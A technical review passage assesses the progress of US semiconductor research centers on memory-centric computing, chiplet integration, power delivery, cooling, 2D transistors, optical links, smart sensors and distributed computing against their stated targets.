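The gallery lists 3,200 TOPS/W for an array of ferroelectric transistors that multiplies single bits. That is about 300 times the peak of CoCoSys's chip, but multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64 single-bit operations, which would reduce the figure to 50 TOPS/W at best. The entry has no baseline, and it isn't clear whether the number is measured or simulated.

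Some of the device work aims to store more data close to the processor rather than to compute in memory. Georgia Tech (2026) reported that its doctoral student Eknath Sarkar won the best demonstration prize at PRISM's 2025 review with a two-tier ferroelectric memory cell, a step toward stacking memory in three dimensions.

### Architecture and software

PRISM's most solid measurements come from commercial processors. For *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024), Wang, Mahar and colleagues wrote a set of tests called Heimdall and ran it on 11 machines. They studied three links that let processors share memory: Compute Express Link (CXL), an open standard that uses the same slots as expansion cards; NVLink-C2C, which joins Nvidia's processors and GPUs; and AMD's Infinity Fabric. Existing programs can use the extra memory without changes,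 which is the kind of compatibility PRISM promised. Heimdall measures how much speed is lost in doing so.

The test measures delay by following a chain of memory locations, each holding the address of the next. Reading from CXL memory took about 50% to 300% longer than reading from ordinary DRAM. Purpose-built CXL devices typically took 200 to 300 nanoseconds, and shared memory outside the server took more than 500.

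The two proprietary links fell well short of their rated speeds. When Nvidia's CPU read from the GPU's memory, NVLink-C2C carried about 134 gigabytes per second out of a rated 450. Infinity Fabric reached less than a quarter of its rated speed for reads between processors. Wang and colleagues could not explain either shortfall. Spreading data over DRAM and CXL memory increased total bandwidth by about 15% on one Intel server, but the language model Llama 3 generally ran slower from CXL memory than from DRAM. These links are a good way to add memory, but they won't make programs 100 times faster.

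CHIME, a 2026 design for running language models on small devices, comes closer to the target. It combines fast DRAM for the model's working data with dense RRAM for its weights in one package, and computes beside both. According to the abstract on PRISM's *Theme 2* page, it is up to 54 times as fast as Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX and up to 246 times as energy-efficient, on models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. These figures are almost certainly simulated, because CHIME relies on a three-dimensional form of DRAM that is not yet a commercial product. Adding RRAM makes the design 2.4 times faster than a version with DRAM alone but only 7% more energy-efficient, so most of the energy saving doesn't depend on RRAM.

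There is less to report on systems and software. The closest result is PIMsynth, a 2025 compiler that PRISM lists under architecture. It produces instructions for memory that computes one bit at a time. In simulation, its code needed at most 1.08 times the resources of hand-optimized code for digital designs and 1.54 times for analog ones. That is good for an automatic tool, but programs must be written in Verilog, a circuit-description language that few application programmers use. PIMsynth therefore does not yet let existing applications run in memory unchanged.

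### The grand challenge applications

PRISM does not appear to have demonstrated either grand challenge application from end to end. For drug development, Patringenaru and Ismael wrote that deciding which compounds should go into clinical trials takes an average of six and a half years, and the researchers hoped to cut this to days. A 100-fold speedup would reduce it to 24 days if computers did all the work, but much of that time goes to laboratory experiments, which better memory can't speed up.

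The protein search is the most relevant recent result, but it covers only one step in identifying proteins. The comparison leaves out preparing the spectra and checking statistically for false matches, and identifying proteins is only a small part of finding a drug.

"Deep Insights" means faster and more accurate analysis of data from many sources. The examples in 2023 were detecting misinformation and giving more natural answers to open-ended questions. Language models now routinely answer such questions on ordinary hardware, so PRISM would have to show that its systems can do it using much less time or energy. UPS, a method for finding the documents that a language model consults before it answers, is a step in that direction. It uses a circuit already present in Intel's latest processors to make the search up to 2.77 times faster at the same accuracy.

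Rosing told KPBS in February 2023 that there would "hopefully" be exciting demonstrations in five years, which gives the center until early 2028.

### Why computing in memory has sold poorly

Engineers conceived of computing in memory several decades ago, but it has had little commercial success. Samsung introduced a version of high-bandwidth memory with built-in processors in 2021, and SK Hynix and the French company UPMEM have developed their own products. The GPUs in AI data centers still use memory that only stores data.

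Ma and Patterson see software as the main problem with putting processors inside memory chips. Such a processor works well only with the data in its own bank, so programmers have to split a language model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need more than a thousand pieces. With the logic on a separate chip nearby, each piece can be 16 to 32 gigabytes, and the same model would need only three to five. Memory with built-in logic also holds less data, costs more per gigabyte and limits how much heat the logic can give off.

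They also expect modest gains, of 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt from processors inside the memory chip and 2 to 5 times from processors nearby. Among memory makers, Samsung presents in-memory processing as its main answer to the bandwidth problem, while SK Hynix questions it and gives priority to better packaging, according to Chiang (2026), in *SK Hynix questions PIM as thermal, packaging limits constrain HBM*.

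The right place to compute depends on the machine. In data centers, the logic can go near the memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qualcomm plans to release such a chip, the AI250, in 2027 and claims more than ten times the effective memory bandwidth. Phones run smaller models for one user at a time, which makes the models easier to divide up. Ma and Patterson accept that processing inside the memory chip may work on phones.

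Samsung offered evidence for this in August 2026 with processors built into LPDDR5X, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. Wang (2026), in *Hot Chips 2026*, reports that the company presented working chips. In Samsung's test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, output rose from 27 to 81.3 tokens (word fragments) per second, and the time for the whole run fell from 12.3 to 5.4 seconds, according to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개*. The memory fits the same package as ordinary LPDDR5X and works with existing memory controllers.

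That is a threefold gain in output from memory with eight times the bandwidth, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). By Amdahl's law, the work that ran eight times faster would have taken about 76% of the original running time, and the other 24% now takes up most of the new running time. Samsung has also started to standardize a successor based on LPDDR6. A standard would help with one of Ma and Patterson's complaints, because phone makers could buy compatible memory from more than one supplier.

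## Chip integration, devices, communication, sensing and distributed computing

Bringing memory closer to the processor depends partly on packaging. CHIMES, the center led by Penn State, works on heterogeneous integration, the joining of separately made chips or materials in one package so that they work almost as a single chip. The other four centers work on what goes into such packages or connects them: SUPREME on materials and transistors, CUbiC on communication, CogniSense on sensors, and ACE on computing spread over many machines.

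### Why not make one large chip?

A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto silicon one field at a time, and a standard field measures 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. To make a larger chip, manufacturers have to stitch several exposures together.

Large chips are also more likely to fail, because a single defect in the wrong place can ruin the whole chip. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), in *CATCH*, describe a cost model that CHIMES partly funded. It estimates the yield, the share of chips that work, as

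Y = (1 + D·A/α)^(−α),

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area, *A* is the area in which a defect does damage, and *α* describes how much the defects cluster.

In the model, a 3-nanometer process has 0.5 defects per square centimeter, and 70% of a chip's area is vulnerable to them. If *α* is 2, a plausible value, a chip of 800 square millimeters has a yield of 17%. Nine smaller chips, or "chiplets", with the same total area would each have a yield of 75%. At the model's price of $0.29 per square millimeter, the silicon for one working large chip costs about $1,340, against $310 for nine working chiplets. Of the splits that Graening and colleagues tried, nine chiplets was the cheapest at 3 nanometers and four was the cheapest at 40 nanometers, where silicon costs much less.

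The saving depends heavily on the defect rate. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, the yields would be 61% for the single large chip and 94% for the chiplets, and the difference in silicon cost would shrink to about $130. Chiplets save money overall only if that difference exceeds the cost of the packaging, the extra testing and the circuits that carry signals between chiplets. The chiplets need testing before assembly because one bad chiplet can spoil the package. If each of the nine has a 99% chance of working, only 91% of the packages will work.

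Splitting a design into chiplets also lets engineers make each part in the process that suits it, such as an older one for analog circuits. *ChipletPart* (Graening, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which CHIMES also supported, presents software that divides a design into chiplets, chooses a process for each and checks that the connections between them are short enough. In the paper's model, mixing processes reduced the cost by up to 43%. The average saving is much smaller, and the paper reports it inconsistently, as 15% in the abstract and 6% in the introduction.

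### Side by side or in a stack

Manufacturers can place chiplets side by side on an interposer, a thin base with fine wiring, or stack them on top of each other. Side-by-side chiplets are easier to cool, but the connections between them become a bottleneck. The circuits that drive these connections have a limited reach, so the contacts must sit in a band near the edge of each chiplet. In a stack, signals can go straight through the silicon over a few micrometers, and the connections can cover the chiplet's whole area.

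Optical links use less energy than copper wires over longer distances, because a wire's energy use rises steeply with length while an optical link's barely changes. In a model from *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (2025), optical links use less energy beyond 15.1 millimeters at 8 gigabits per second.

One of CHIMES's targets from 2023 is "reconfigurable photonic connectivity" with a 100-fold improvement over the state of the art. On the slide, Younkin does not specify whether that means speed, energy or the number of connections in a given area, so success would be hard to judge. CHIMES gives a more precise long-term goal on its website: more than 500 terabytes per second through each square millimeter, at femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit. The energy figure is essential because moving that much data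 would use 4,000 watts per square millimeter at one picojoule per bit, compared with 4 watts at one femtojoule.

### H3DFact, a stacked design for AI

*H3DFact* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), by CoCoSys researchers, is an early example of what stacking could do for AI. It presents a design for a three-layer chip that searches for an object's shape, color and position from its vector, as CogSys also does.

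The upper two layers compute in RRAM, which needs fairly high voltages to write and so suits an older 40-nanometer process. The bottom layer holds the digital circuits and the converters for the RRAM's analog output, made in a 16-nanometer process. On a flat chip with RRAM, everything would have to use the 40-nanometer process.

| Design | Process | Silicon area (mm²) | TOPS per mm² | TOPS/W | Accuracy |
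|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, SRAM only | 16 nm | 0.114 | 13.3 | 50.1 | 95.8% |
| Flat, RRAM and SRAM | 40 nm | 0.544 | 2.8 | 60.6 | 99.3% |
| Stacked (H3DFact) | 40 nm and 16 nm | 0.091 | 15.5 | 60.6 | 99.3% |

H3DFact's stacked design has 5.5 times the compute density of the flat RRAM chip and the same energy efficiency. Compared with the flat SRAM chip, it is about 1.2 times better on both measures. The abstract's two figures, 5.5 times the compute density and 1.2 times the energy efficiency of flat designs, therefore come from different comparisons. The gain over the SRAM chip is modest for a much more complicated manufacturing process, but the stack is also more accurate because the natural noise in RRAM helps the search, as the added noise does in CogSys.

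These results are simulated. Wan and colleagues measured the noise on real 40-nanometer RRAM chips but did not build the stack. The simulated stack stays below 48 °C, about 4 degrees hotter than the flat design. But the published figures imply that it uses only 23 milliwatts, so the result is of little use for predicting how hot stacks that use kilowatts would get.

### Delivering 50 kilowatts

CHIMES also aimed to deliver 50 kilowatts at more than 80% efficiency. At 80%, a system would draw 62.5 kilowatts and lose 12.5 kilowatts as heat during delivery.

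The difficulty is the current, because processors run at less than 1 volt, and even at 1 volt, 50 kilowatts requires 50,000 amperes. The heat lost in a wire equals its resistance times the square of the current. Today's servers usually convert 48 volts to about 1 volt beside the processor and then send the large current sideways across the circuit board.

*A Comprehensive Design Framework for Vertical Power Delivery in High-Performance Computing* (Krishnakumar, Popryho and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing tens to hundreds of small converters directly under the chips. Power travels sideways at 48 volts, which takes 1/48 of the current needed at 1 volt, so the same wire loses about 1/2,300 as much power. Only the last, very short vertical path carries the full current. CHIMES funded the work.

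| Power delivery | Efficiency | Power drawn for a 50 kW load | Lost as heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing systems (upper limit) | 70% | 71.4 kW | 21.4 kW |
| CHIMES target (minimum) | 80% | 62.5 kW | 12.5 kW |
| New design, converters under 54% of the chip area | 84% | 59.5 kW | 9.5 kW |
| New design, converters under 75% of the chip area | 87.6% | 57.1 kW | 7.1 kW |

CHIMES has met this target only in modeled figures. The design needs several layers of substrate with embedded switches, capacitors and inductors, and Krishnakumar and colleagues describe making such a stack as an open challenge. Their comparison with existing systems also relies on old hardware, namely Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, and a server built around it.

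The voltage also has to stay steady. According to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026), the current in a GPU can change by 2,000 amperes or more per microsecond when it goes from idle to full load. The power network's impedance (resistance to changing current) can be at most the permitted voltage drop divided by the jump in current. For a 0.8-volt chip that tolerates a 5% drop, a jump of 1,000 amperes limits the impedance to 0.04 volts divided by 1,000 amperes, or 40 millionths of an ohm.

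In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, moving the converter from 50 millimeters away to directly below the chip reduced the inductance of the power path by nearly half, but fast fluctuations still depended on the capacitors and the wiring layers. Without capacitors to smooth the supply, the CHIMES design has a steady voltage drop of up to 2.7% and a temporary one of up to 9%. A typical chip allows about 10% in total, so a real version would probably need capacitors.

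The 80% target now looks modest. *Toward Multi-kW Power Delivery Methodologies for Advanced 3D Heterogeneous Integration* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an overview that CHIMES partly funded, argues that these systems need efficiencies close to or above 90%. It also notes that no general method yet exists for designing the power supply of a package with many different chiplets.

### Getting the heat out

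Almost all the power that reaches a chip becomes heat, and the inner layers of a stack have no exposed surface to cool. Yue and colleagues expect stacked systems to produce 1 to 10 watts per square millimeter, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 in traditional flat systems. CHIMES's third target, to remove more than 1 kilowatt per square centimeter, corresponds to the top of that range.

If a chip may not exceed 85 °C and its coolant is at 25 °C, then at 1,000 watts per square centimeter, everything between the transistors and the coolant can add only 0.06 degrees for each watt per square centimeter. The power delivery design would produce less heat per square centimeter. At 2 amperes per square millimeter, the density that Krishnakumar and colleagues use in a one-kilowatt example, a 50-kilowatt system would cover 250 square centimeters and produce about 200 watts on each, plus the converters' own losses.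 Even so, the converters' switches can exceed 100 °C. One remedy is to pump liquid through tiny channels inside the package, which Choi, Krishnakumar and colleagues study in *Substrate-Embedded Microfluidic Cooling of Distributed Vertical Power Delivery Architectures*.

CHIMES is also working on diamond layers that spread heat, and in 2026 it added research groups for heat removal and for photonic connections in glass. It does not appear to have published a result that can be compared with either the heat target or the photonic target. After its fourth annual review, in August 2026, CHIMES reported 18 "breakthrough technologies" without naming them or giving figures for them. It also reported that it has supported 187 students and postdocs, and that 85 of the students have gone to work in the semiconductor industry.

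### SUPREME and thinner transistors

Cornell's center, SUPREME, looks for materials that could replace or supplement silicon. As manufacturers make the silicon channel of a transistor thinner, electric charges scatter more at its surfaces and move more slowly. Some other materials still conduct well in a sheet one molecular layer thick. But low-power logic needs both n-type transistors, in which electrons carry the current, and p-type transistors, in which "holes" (missing electrons) carry it. The p-type transistors made from these thin materials have been weaker than the n-type.

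SUPREME-funded researchers have largely closed that gap. In *High-current p-type transistors from precursor-engineered synthetic monolayer WSe2*, Hoang, Neilson and colleagues (2025) made p-type transistors from tungsten diselenide that carried up to 888 microamperes per micrometer of width at 1 volt. That was a record for a single layer of the material and comparable to the best n-type transistors made from single-layer molybdenum disulfide. The main advance was a cleaner way to grow the crystal. Heating the furnace to 1,000 °C before each run removed residues from the previous one, so the film had far fewer charged defects.

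The record comes from the best device, after the team added a coating and applied electrical stress to increase the current. Among 14 short transistors, the switch-on voltage had a standard deviation of about 0.2 volts, which is a lot for a chip that runs on 0.7 volts. The metal contacts are probably the next thing to improve, since they appear to account for most of the remaining resistance.

SUPREME's target is a 10- to 100-fold improvement "at system level", which can't be calculated from a transistor's current alone. More current makes a transistor switch faster, but a computer's speed also depends on its wires and memory. A meaningful comparison with the target would require building a circuit from these transistors, or at least simulating a complete processor.

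The center planned to search for promising materials by computer and then use chip facilities at MIT and Cornell to build devices from the best ones. The search has produced at least one candidate, a single layer of tungsten disulfide. Calculations in *High-throughput screening of 2D materials identifies p-type monolayer WS2* (2025), which SUPREME also funded, suggest that holes could move through it very fast.

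### CUbiC and the energy cost of a bit

CUbiC, at Columbia, aims to close the gap between how fast computers calculate and how fast they communicate. Its target is more than 10 terabits per second at less than 1 picojoule per bit, or under 10 watts for a link running at 10 terabits per second.

Commercial optical links have already reached similar speeds. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) lists an 8-terabit optical chiplet from Ayar Labs and a 114-terabit device from Lightmatter. Low energy use is harder to achieve. Broadcom and Intel have optical links that use about 5 picojoules per bit, which would be 50 watts at 10 terabits per second.

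Much of that energy goes to the electronics that send and receive the light. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms* lists 0.05 picojoules per bit for the circuit that drives the modulator, which writes data onto the light, and 1.9 for a circuit that recovers the timing of the incoming signal. The second figure is almost twice CUbiC's energy budget. To get below 1 picojoule per bit, engineers would have to simplify the timing circuit or do without it, for example by sending a timing signal alongside the data.

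*Zero-change foundry compatible silicon photonics MEMS optical switch* (2026), funded by CUbiC, describes a switch that uses microscopic moving parts to redirect light on a silicon chip. A commercial chip factory can make it without changing its process. Such a switch can connect different computers without converting the light to electricity and back, which saves energy. But it is only one component, so its performance is not enough to determine how much energy a complete link would use.

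Younkin's slide describes the target as "edge-to-cloud wireless", meaning from small devices to data centers, but the commercial links above use fiber. Wireless links are much harder to make efficient because most of the transmitted power never reaches the receiver. An efficient fiber link would therefore meet only part of the target as worded.

### CogniSense and the data that sensors don't need to send

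Sensors can now produce more data than computers can use. Yue and colleagues give the example of a four-megapixel camera that reads out two bits per pixel a million times a second. It would produce 8 terabits per second, and just moving that data would take 40 watts at 5 picojoules per bit.

CogniSense, at Georgia Tech, wants sensors that decide what to record. A sensor might look closely at a moving car and use little power on the empty road around it. Jane Gu, one of the center's researchers, told UC Davis that the system would use "attention" to extract the most useful information with as little processing and energy as possible. Gu works on imaging with very high-frequency radio waves, between microwaves and infrared light. (UC Davis puts the center's funding at $28.2 million, which would leave $37.5 million for CoCoSys from the total that the two centers share.)

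Sending only the pixels that change can save less data than the share of changed pixels suggests, because each report must also include the pixel's position. In a camera with four million pixels, the position takes 22 bits, so a report needs 24 bits instead of 2. If 1% of the pixels change, the camera sends about one eighth as much data as it would for the whole picture. If more than about one pixel in twelve changes, sending the whole picture takes less data.

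The 2023 goals for CogniSense include less digital data, a compact sensor and the ability to trade power against the quality of perception. They have no numerical targets, so results cannot show whether the center has met them. Producing less data would not be enough alone, since a sensor could do that by failing to detect a pedestrian. A fair test would give an ordinary sensor and a CogniSense sensor the same amount of power and compare how many objects each detects.

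### ACE and the computers of 2030

ACE, which the University of Illinois leads, works on programs that run on many machines at once. Adding machines creates delays. If each request needs answers from 100 servers, and each server is slow 1% of the time, 63% of requests will wait for at least one slow server. Specialized processors help only with the calculations, so ACE combines them with work on memory, communication and security. It calls the result "evolvable" because engineers should be able to add or replace parts without redesigning the rest.

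ACE aims for 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of the computers of 2030. This is the most ambitious of the numerical targets and the hardest to check, because its baseline was seven years in the future when the center wrote it. If efficiency doubles every two years, the computers of 2030 will be about 11 times as efficient as those of 2023, and ACE would have to beat the 2023 machines by a factor of about 1,100. If efficiency doubles every three years, the factor is about 500.

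No ACE result can be compared with that target yet. Before 2030, the center could at least commit to a set of programs and a baseline forecast so that others could follow its progress.

### Work that passes between centers

The sponsors hoped that the centers would use each other's results, and SUPREME planned in 2023 to make prototype devices for the system centers. There appears to be no public example of a SUPREME device in another center's system. CHIMES would be a natural first user, since it is developing ways to grow thin materials on top of finished silicon chips. The growth temperature must stay below about 400 °C to avoid damaging the circuits underneath. Hoang and colleagues grew their film on sapphire, so a manufacturer would have to transfer it to the chip or find a cooler way to grow it.

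H3DFact is the clearest case of an idea that moved between centers. Its scheme for sharing circuits between memory layers follows an earlier stacked design by a Georgia Tech group that included Shimeng Yu and Muhannad Bakir, who are both CHIMES investigators. But CoCoSys is also at Georgia Tech, so the researchers might well have worked together without JUMP 2.0.

Some researchers work for more than one center. Eric Pop's Stanford group makes phase-change memory for PRISM, and he is also one of the two lead scientists on SUPREME's tungsten diselenide transistors.
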